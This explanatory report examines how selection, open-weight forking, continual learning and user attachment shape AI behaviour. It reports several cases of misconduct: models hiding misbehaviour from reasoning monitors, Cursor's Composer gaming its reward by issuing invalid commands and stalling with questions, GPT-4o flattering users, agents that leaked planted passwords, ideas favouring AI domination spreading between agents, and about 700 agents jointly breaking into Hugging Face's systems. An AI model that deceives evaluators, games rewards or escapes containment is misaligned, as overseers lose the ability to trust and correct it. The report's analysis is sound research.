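People today can refuse to deploy or fund systems they judge to be self-directed, so they don't have to rely on repairs. Lo and Zhao represent this refusal as a penalty that reduces a system's replication. They compare four variants: one that is self-directed, one that really helps, one that only looks helpful to evaluators, and one that escapes human control. In their example, helping reduces normal growth by 10%, looking helpful by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge honest helpers and undisguised self-directed systems 10% of the time. The table gives each variant's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or penalties.

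| Penalty | Self-directed | Really helps | Only looks helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The helpful variant wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-direction. Evaluators mistakenly penalise some honest systems but always pass the fakes, so a very strong penalty hurts only the honest systems.

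In this model, better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment. If evaluators made mistakes 5% of the time instead of 10%, even the harshest penalty would not be too strong. Penalties would still fail if faking took less effort than helping. The model pessimistically assumes that evaluators never catch a fake. If they caught some, a heavy penalty would also deter faking. Whether deception beats honesty in the model depends partly on the penalty and the error rate, which people can change, whereas Harris assumes that deception adds to fitness.

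Some evidence for the basic mechanism comes from training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

Control also requires people who can still manage without AI. Lo and Zhao treat this independence as another kind of insurance. If AI that people depend on has a 6% chance of failing in a human generation, and staying independent reduces people's growth to 30% below normal, selection favours independence in 20% of people. More reliable AI would lower that share and weaken people's ability to impose penalties.

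### What happens after control ends

Even if control succeeds and nearly every system is helpful, selection moves the population towards whatever share of helpful systems the new conditions favour once AI can reproduce without permission. If people restore systems at random and helping reduces a variant's reproduction by 5% per cycle, the number of fully helpful systems falls by about 92% relative to self-directed ones over 50 cycles, which is roughly one human generation.

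If people keep targeting their restoration, the decline can be much slower. In three simulated cases, the average helpful share was at least 87% over the first 50 cycles, but it eventually fell close to 48%, 38% and 20%, typically after 600 to 2,200 cycles. In the 20% case, people needed a third of copies to help, so the population would have looked safe for a long time before it became dangerous.

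Later training can also undo good conduct. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that learns rules from human rewards and then trains in a setting that rewards only finishing the task. The more the agent has learned from people, the longer the later training takes to undo its good conduct, but the agent may start to break rules well before its usual behaviour changes.

### How far to trust the model

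Lo and Zhao didn't fit the model to data. It requires failures that eliminate every copy nobody restores, and they know of no record of such failures. They drew 400,000 random combinations of plausible values for AI that can't restore itself. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of them and enough helping for human survival in 2.4%. More favourable assumptions raise the second figure to 99.7%, so these figures aren't forecasts. Adding a reward for good conduct worth 20% of normal yield, with everything else unchanged, raises it from 2.4% to 36.4%. Regularly rewarding good conduct therefore looks more promising than relying on repairs after disasters.

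The model assumes that helping people makes an AI spread less. This makes sense for restraint, or for public services that nobody pays for. It makes less sense for useful work that customers buy, since that work brings in money for more copies, although agents that have to support themselves have earned little so far. Customers may also pay for flattery, but the model can't represent this because it counts each action as either helping people in general or harming them.

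The model also assumes that copies of the same lineage choose independently, but copies of one AI model often act alike. If every copy takes the same action in a given cycle, the lineage can't reduce its risk by having some copies help while others don't, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none. In the example with a 5% penalty, selection then favours full helpfulness only if self-restoration is below about 9% of human capacity when targeting is perfect, or if targeting is more than about 93% accurate when there is no self-restoration.

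Selection may be too slow to matter at today's pace. In the same example, a lineage with the ideal 40% share grows only about 1.2% faster per cycle than a fully helpful one. If it started at a hundredth of the helpful lineage's size, it would need at least 380 cycles on average to catch up, or 190 years if each cycle took six months.

Agents that copy themselves every week could complete those cycles in about seven years, but the favoured share might also change. If a shared failure happens once every 25 years on average, its probability is 2% per six-month cycle but only 0.08% per weekly cycle. If helping still uses 5% of each cycle's resources, the favoured share falls from 40% to about 1.5%. If the percentage used per cycle shrinks in proportion to the cycle's length, the share stays at 40%.

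## Open-weight models that others copy, modify and merge

People can favour helpful AI only if they control which systems get copied. The developer of a closed model has that control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of other people decide which versions to copy, each for their own reasons.

### What people do with published weights

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) puts the number of public models there at more than 3 million. Anyone who downloads one can run it unchanged or make a new model from it, mainly in three ways:

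- Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions.
- Compression stores each weight less precisely. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each but only 13.5 at half a byte, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Averaging needs files with the same layout, so people usually merge forks of the same base model, the original from which a family descends.

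People who modify or merge open-weight models can upload the result for others to build on. The original developer does little of this work. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 versions of Qwen models in one popular compressed format, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

A developer who regrets a release can delete its own page, but copies remain on private disks, other people's accounts and other websites.

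### Family trees on Hugging Face

Uploaders to Hugging Face can tag a model with the name of its parent and say whether they fine-tuned, compressed or merged it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own. The longest family lines spanned nearly 40 generations.

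The researchers then compared models by the words in their tags and other listed details, giving rare words more weight. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, as heredity requires. But two forks of the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each fork randomly changed a tenth of its traits, it would share 90% of them with its parent and only about 81% with a sibling. The similarity between siblings suggests that forks tend to change in the same direction.

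Several traits did drift in a consistent direction:

- Licences became more permissive. About 15% of offspring had a different licence from their parent, and a single ordering, running broadly from restrictive to permissive, accounts for 84% of the changes. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who shares a modified model to pass on its terms, which ban some uses. Forks that drop this licence mostly switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans.
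- Documentation got thinner. A parent's description was about twice as long as its offspring's, and about 30% of derived models had text marked as automatically generated.
- Models that listed many languages had offspring that listed few, most often English.

Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain part of it, since an uploader may never have read the original licence.

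In the Price equation, these drifts belong to the transmission term because they are differences between parents and their own offspring. They don't show that forks with looser licences or thinner documentation leave more descendants. Selection may favour the opposite traits. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the 1,000 most-downloaded models were better documented than the 1,000 least-downloaded. If downloads lead to forks, good documentation helps a model reproduce, even though documentation thins because people who make forks write so little of it. Licences may follow a similar pattern. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with open-use licences had a smaller share of downloads in 2025 than before, even though forks tend to drift towards such licences.

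All of these traits are labels that uploaders supply. Researchers now have the family trees they need to determine whether hobbyists are changing AI in one direction or many. But the study didn't test how the models behave, so it can't show whether flattery, for example, increases or decreases from one generation of models to the next.

### Who chooses among forks

Users choose models by downloading them, and their choices are very uneven. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

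Leaderboards influence those choices. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) argues that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption because users tend to pick the best open model by default. The hosting site also influences those choices, since it ranks models and can remove accounts. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy.

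People who repackage models now form a layer between the developer and the user. Longpre and colleagues found that a few such organisations accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring report that these intermediaries steer much of what typical users can run. Companies that build on open models also choose among them, and sometimes pay for a fork with the traits they want.

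People other than the original developer make nearly all of the choices about which open-weight models to copy, modify and merge, so the developer did not set the criteria for selection.

Developers' and users' choices often agree. Developers want capable models that many people use, and users want capable models that run on their own machines. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes how a widely adopted model attracts more forks, which bring in more users. The choices conflict when a developer has built in a restriction that some users don't want.

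### Forks that no longer refuse

Developers of the major open-weight models usually train them to refuse some harmful requests. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for forks whose makers had deliberately removed this behaviour. It found 3,471 such forks published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Together they made up about half a percent of the models on the site. An AI classifier sorted the results without human checks, so the counts are approximate.

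Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the work. After that, they published about 338 a month.

People also copy some of these forks much more than others. They made an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Three repackaging accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public, so user demand influences which forks it copies.

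People choosing among models therefore don't reliably favour what the developer intended. But the counts don't show that removing refusals makes a fork fitter, because 10a Labs didn't count how often people copy otherwise similar forks that still refuse. Many users may pick a fork for its writing style or its size and hardly notice what it refuses.

Removing refusals can also change traits that nobody meant to change. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and modified models on a betting task that the originals never refused. The modified models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The modified Gemma also expressed less confidence than the original, while the modified Qwen expressed more. If such modified models spread because people want fewer refusals, optimism will spread with them.

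Hugging Face could slow the spread by acting against the busiest repackagers, but the effect would be limited. One of the three accounts has already disappeared from the site, along with its 936 compressed copies, but according to 10a Labs, copies made from those are still in circulation.

### Fixing a trait before release

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to leave out the knowledge those refusals protect. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still gained 48 points instead of 57.5.

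Most of the ability evidently doesn't depend on the missing material. A model that writes and debugs software well can work out many attacks without that material, and Moonshot could hardly remove its coding skill without ruining the product.

Moonshot's partial removal of hacking knowledge may last longer than a refusal would. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding the material and training on it. Kimi's size makes that training harder. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the class of 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Makers of refusal-free forks mostly work with far smaller models. About 41% of the forks 10a Labs found have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on the household devices where researchers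 fear AI could copy itself.

Some evidence suggests that forks rarely gain a major ability their parent lacked. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, looked at 22,928 fine-tuned offspring of text-only models and found that only 50 (0.2%) were listed as handling images as well as text. This comparison probably makes Moonshot's method look more effective than it is, because a model usually needs new components to process images, while material about cyberattacks is mostly ordinary text and code.

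A direct test would be to train Kimi on the missing material and measure how much of it is needed to bring the score back to 90.5%. If a few thousand examples are enough, a well-funded criminal group could do it, and a single upload would make the retrained model available to everyone else.

### Traits that cross between lineages

A fork can inherit traits from more than one parent. Someone could merge a fork that writes good code with one that never refuses, and the merged model might do both. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction. They expect that if merging becomes more common, nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family.

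Software can also search for good merges. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes models made by evolutionary merging, which tries combinations of parent models and keeps the ones that do well. By April 2026 people had downloaded these models more than 96,000 times, and about two-thirds of those downloads were of copies repackaged by others. But in the study by Longpre and colleagues, merged models accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023.

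Distillation can pass traits between lineages that can't be merged, including from a closed model to an open one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

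In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the accusation is right, closed American models have passed on traits to the lineages from which most new forks descend, without their developers choosing to. Family trees built from parent tags would miss this, because the tags record descent through weights, not through training data. The experiments with owls suggest that hidden preferences rarely pass between different base models, but visible habits can. The OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins might help trace this. If a Chinese model of the same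 period also mentioned goblins unusually often, it probably picked up the habit from OpenAI's models, though perhaps only through ChatGPT answers posted online.

### How far selection among forks can go

Most forks leave no descendants. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned offspring, but only 40,922 chains that continued for another generation. Even if every chain ran through a different fork, at least 78% of the fine-tuned forks had no fine-tuned offspring at the time of the study, though some were new and may have been fine-tuned since.

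Selection needs more generations than that to change much. A trait with a 1.2-fold advantage that starts in 1% of a population reaches only 1.2% after one generation.

A few base models also dominate. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and similar adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day. By December there were more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Alibaba had already counted more than 300,000 in August. Whichever count is right, a trait that Alibaba builds into its next base model could reach more forks within months than a hobbyist's change is ever likely to.

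New base models still come mostly from companies that can afford to train them, and major abilities tend to appear first in those models. Cebrian found that about 60% of the models that handle images and text had no recorded parent. Of the fine-tuned models with this ability, 94.5% had inherited it from a parent.

Each new base model also draws people away from older families. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Meta's share of new adaptations peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. As people moved from Meta's Llama models to Qwen, they left behind the traits that had become common among Llama's forks, except any they carried over in their training data.

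## AI systems that keep learning after release

An AI system can also change gradually, without anyone switching to a new base model. A developer who tested it on launch day may then know little about how it behaves six months later.

AI systems can keep learning after release in three ways. An agent can write notes and memory files and read them in later tasks. A developer can keep retraining a model on users' reactions and release a new version every few hours or days. Or a running copy can update its own weights as it works.

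| | Notes and memory files | Frequent retraining | Weights that update while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Text that the agent reads | The weights that all copies share | The weights of one copy |
| Who inherits the change | Any copy that reads the same files | Every copy, at the next update | Nobody, unless someone copies or merges those weights |
| Whether the developer can inspect it | Yes, if it has access to the files | Only by testing, but one test covers every copy | Only by testing each copy |
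| Whether the developer can undo it | By deleting the files, if it can find them all | By restoring an earlier version | By resetting the copy, which also erases what it usefully learned |
| Commercial use in late 2026 | Standard | A few companies | A research method when the year began |

*DriftGuard* (2026), a November paper on detecting harmful memories, describes persistent memory as a standard component of commercial agents.

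Frequent retraining is much rarer. The clearest examples are in coding, where it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer worked. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, retrains its model on users' reactions, and Cognition, another coding company, reports that feedback from real use drives its training runs. A startup called Trajectory retrains open-weight models for other businesses, including one that builds customer support agents. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* quotes a Trajectory founder saying that only "a couple companies" are getting close to continual learning.

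In early 2026, S&P Global pointed to a research method called TTT-E2E, which updates a model's weights while the model runs, as a possible route to continual learning. Cursor and Trajectory describe retraining instead.

### Why learning after release weakens control

Safety tests evaluate a system at one moment, so if the system keeps learning afterward, the results describe an earlier version than the one people are using.

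Memory also makes copies diverge. Suppose a law firm and a teenager each use the same assistant for a year. Both copies have the same weights, but one now has notes about contracts and the other has notes about friendships. The developer would have to test copies with thousands of different memories to find out how often they flatter people.

Selection can act on these differences. An owner might copy a useful agent's files to a second machine and wipe the memory of an agent that keeps raising objections. Traits that keep users happy or get tasks finished would then survive, and the developer might never see the owners' choices.

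### How inherited learning differs from random mutation

Mutations in DNA arise regardless of what an organism needs, so a population may wait a long time for a useful one and then many generations for it to spread. Learning, by contrast, moves behaviour towards whatever feedback rewards. A later copy of an AI system can start from what an earlier one learned, as when small models in Anthropic's replication tests left notes for their successors.

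The example in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, in which inherited learning cut adaptation time from about 145 generations to 22, has no mutation. So without learning, the population can adapt only if some members already behave in the best way, and each tenfold cut in their starting share adds about 28 generations. Inherited learning works even if no members start out behaving that way. In the long run it is also faster than selection if it closes more than 7.8% of the remaining gap per generation.

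The speed is useful only if the feedback rewards the right behaviour. In the same example, 60% of the best lineage's copies take one action and 40% take another. If the evaluator wrongly rewards a 55% share for the first action, a learning lineage will settle at 55% and appear to have reached its goal, and trying more variants will only get it there sooner.

Selection still favours a rival lineage that has the correct 60%, because real results determine how fast each one grows. But the rival's advantage is now about 0.5% per generation, compared with 8% over the lineage's original behaviour. A rival that starts as one copy in 10,000 therefore needs about 1,800 generations, instead of about 114, to reach half the population. A nearly correct target does less damage per generation, but selection takes much longer to remove the error. In this model, damage means only lost growth, but a flaw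 that hardly slows an AI lineage could still be serious for its users.

### The flattery update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which users' reactions pushed a model towards flattery. The update included a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that this was common. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

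OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users and AI experts soon complained, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI had been monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the previous version back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

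OpenAI reversed the update about four days after it had reached everyone. It could act that fast because every copy ran on servers it controlled. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. Retiring GPT-4o altogether later proved much harder, because some users had become attached to it.

### Retraining every five hours

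Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. At that rate, it could release about 19 versions in four days. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026.

Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions. Cursor's software turns users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. The new version must pass automatic tests before release. In a trial with users, code edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

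The model also learned two unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model gave a tool an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Staff fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Staff saw in their monitoring data that its editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

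Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because people with work to finish notice when a model doesn't help them. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. But the people who tried the flattering GPT-4o in OpenAI's test were also real users, and they liked it. Cursor noticed the fall in editing because it was tracking the editing rate. A change in how often Composer agrees with a bad plan might have gone unnoticed.

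Testing every version can still miss gradual change if each test checks only for a drop from the previous version. Suppose the tests can't detect a change of less than half a percentage point. With an update every five hours, a trait could shift by almost 17 points in a week without any version failing. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

### Drift from memory alone

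Behaviour can change even if the weights stay fixed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one diabetic patient. Months later another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant puts the first patient's details in its reply. This happens without any attack on the system, because the assistant has accumulated enough notes for the wrong ones to look relevant.

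Measuring how memory affects an agent's safety is difficult because the agent's tasks also change over time. When the researchers ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, even a version without memory accumulated violations as the emails became more sensitive. They therefore saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each saved state with the same 40 requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the same model answered safely without it.

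One study compared eight memory designs on simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. The violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% in designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, in a design that used mostly recent material. Shuffling the order of the interactions didn't remove the rise, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

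The percentages are too high to apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, and an AI judge did the scoring. A human who checked a sample confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had blamed on memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes don't depend on how much is in memory, so the upward trend is real. That isn't certain, because a judge that sees more stored material has more to misread.

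Their second experiment avoids the problem. They planted unique fake passwords in the files of agents built on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, and used a program to search for leaks. Each agent had 20 routine programming tasks and up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about unrelated work. In all seven combinations of model and platform tested, leaks became more common as the notes grew. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 tasks) and 30% on SecLaw (six of 20). With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little. No agent flagged its actions as unsafe.

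Memory can also drift because agents rewrite it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can change the strength of a preference, which it treats as one of several forms of drift. For instance, "likes short answers" might become "wants short answers" and then "never give explanations". A developer who read only the final note could not tell that the user had never asked for this.

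### Whether behaviour spreads between agents

If agents read one another's messages and save what they read, a habit could pass between them without retraining. The largest natural test is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied the network when it had about 2.6 million registered agents, many with memories that lasted between sessions.

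They found "interaction without influence": agents posted and commented in huge numbers, but what they wrote hardly changed in response to votes or to the agents they talked to. No agent stayed influential for long. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises other research, which found that agents mainly broadcast and reply to each other far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky.

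This is fairly good evidence that putting millions of agents together isn't enough to make behaviour spread. But Li and colleagues published less than a month after the site opened, and they analysed public posts. An instruction that changed what an agent did on its owner's computer might not have appeared in those posts.

Ideas can spread between AI agents in laboratory experiments. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents to work on a shared project and gave one of them a cause to promote, such as a love of whales. They counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end. Whale advocacy spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project". The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among copies of Claude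 Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

The researchers bred these messages by having a language model vary the original instructions over several generations, each time keeping the versions that converted the most agents. The experiment shows that ideas can adapt to spread through agents' memories, but not how often this would happen without researchers selecting them. The messages spread little when the first agent could reach the others only through a go-between, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

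Evidence from less controlled settings is harder to interpret. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted with agents for two weeks and documented failures that included unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites a larger 2026 case in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation that August found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on a message board. Many may have joined because of the messages, but copies of one model often reach the same idea independently, so the count alone doesn't show how much of the behaviour spread between agents.

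### What a central update can overwrite

Developers can counter drift with a single update that replaces the weights of every copy they host, as OpenAI's rollback did. Frequent retraining makes this easier. Cursor, for example, can ship a correction within hours of finding a problem. Updating every copy together also keeps the copies alike, so selection has little variation to act on. But a mistake in an update reaches all users just as quickly.

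Updating a model's weights does not change its memory files. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which restoring an agent's original visible instructions did not restore its original behaviour while its memory remained. *EVOMAL* describes a similar effect in coding agents that write their own reusable skills. After the researchers removed the source of a planted pattern, the pattern persisted through those skills in some models but died out in others.

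How far a system drifts over time depends heavily on how much of the drift survives each update. Suppose drift adds 4 percentage points of flattery between one update and the next. If each update removes the whole increase, flattery never rises more than 4 points above its starting level. If half of the accumulated increase survives in memory each time, it settles at 8 points just before each update and 4 just after. If all of it survives, updates don't limit the increase.

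A developer that hosts the memories can delete them, or could test them regularly with the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues. But users value an assistant that remembers them, so deleting all the memories would be unpopular. An agent like OpenClaw keeps its notes as ordinary files on its owner's computer, where the model's developer can't reach them. When the owner switches to a newer model, that model reads the old notes too.

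## Users who keep a model alive after its developer retires it

Some people don't want to switch to a newer model, but they have little say if the one they use is closed. If the developer stops running it and builds nothing from it, the lineage ends. Retirement is therefore the simplest way to get rid of an unwanted trait.

But users can make retiring a model expensive by cancelling their subscriptions. In a made-up example, an old model costs $1 million a month to run and has 200,000 users who each pay $20 a month. If 10% of them cancelled when the model was retired, the developer would lose $400,000 a month in revenue, which is less than it would save in running costs. If 30% cancelled, it would lose $1.2 million a month and would be better off keeping the model.

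A trait that makes people attached to a model can keep it in use longer. VentureBeat describes a "loyalty loop" in which a model trained to please people gets more use, and its most devoted users then campaign to keep it.

### How GPT-4o came back, and how it ended

The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

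Users flooded a Reddit question session with Sam Altman to ask for GPT-4o back, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report on the campaign. Altman soon agreed that paying subscribers could keep choosing the model, and it was back within days. He said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to offer older models.

The dispute flared up again in late September, when users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered emotional messages with a different model from the one they had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and called it a safety measure.

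On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it didn't reverse the decision. Business customers could use the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April. Software developers can still pay for access to two dated versions, but OpenAI's deprecations page lists their shutdown date as 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although on the same page it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

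The campaign continued on 28 February, when about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. By 11 October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded to these later demands.

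### How many people wanted it, and why

OpenAI said in its January notice that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't give the total number of users, but if that was the 500 million weekly users it had reported the previous spring, 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

*Save GPT-4o*, a petition for open weights, objects that the 0.1% figure understates demand, because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users couldn't select the old model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it. That is still a small minority, and the petition had only 472 signatures by October.

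In the notice, OpenAI also said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said it could now retire the model because newer ones had improved in these respects and nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed campaigners' reasons in 1,482 posts and found signs of personal attachment, such as companionship, in 402 of them (27%). Only 93 posts expressed both attachment and dependence on the model for work.

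In the largest study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 42% wanted continued access and 3.5% wanted long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

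These figures describe committed campaigners. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. An AI model sorted the posts, and so far one person has rechecked 200 of them for one of the study's three main questions, with moderate to good agreement.

Users often complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes that the models had become less empathetic. If the assessment is right, a developer may not win users over by matching the old model on a measurable trait. Users may miss a particular way of talking, or a history they feel they share with the old model.

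### How much survival attachment bought

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in the first days after GPT-4o's withdrawal, warns that attachment may keep systems running for longer than is technically optimal. User protest extended the model's time in ChatGPT from 451 days to 641.

If a developer launched equal numbers of models that users loved and models that they didn't, and the two kinds always had these lifespans, the loved models would make up 59% of those on offer at any time. Their share of use would be much smaller, because most people move to the new default. In its last weeks, GPT-4o was still available but handled few conversations.

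Its traits could still persist by other means. The table shows the main ways people attached to a model can keep it, or part of it, in circulation.

| Route | What survives | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reverses its decision | The whole model | Happened in August 2025, for six months |
| The developer trains a successor to resemble it | The traits that the developer chooses to copy | Happened in part with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
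| The developer keeps the weights | A file that the developer could run again | Anthropic has promised this; OpenAI has made no such promise to the campaigners |
| The developer publishes the weights | The whole model, beyond recall | Has not happened for GPT-4o |
| Users rebuild the persona on another model | Its manner and memories | Users report doing it; nobody has measured the likeness |
| Another company buys the service | The models, brand and accounts | Character.AI has a buyer, but needs court approval |

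How closely successors resemble the retired model probably matters most for selection. OpenAI said in its notice that feedback from GPT-4o's fans "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a changed personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A small group's attachment therefore affected a model that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI still decided how far to follow the feedback. It had also presented GPT-5 as an improvement because the model encouraged less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. OpenAI was therefore trying to keep GPT-4o's warmth without encouraging that reliance.

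Rebuilding is harder to assess. *Open Source GPT-4o*, another petition, announced guides for recreating the model on open-weight ones such as DeepSeek-V3. A user could give such a model a description of GPT-4o's manner or train it on saved conversations (a form of distillation). Either method could reproduce the emojis and the reassuring tone but miss much of how GPT-4o handled unfamiliar requests. A blind test with former GPT-4o users would show how much of the difference they noticed.

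### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in making retirement reversible. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement about its development and use, and records any preferences about future models.

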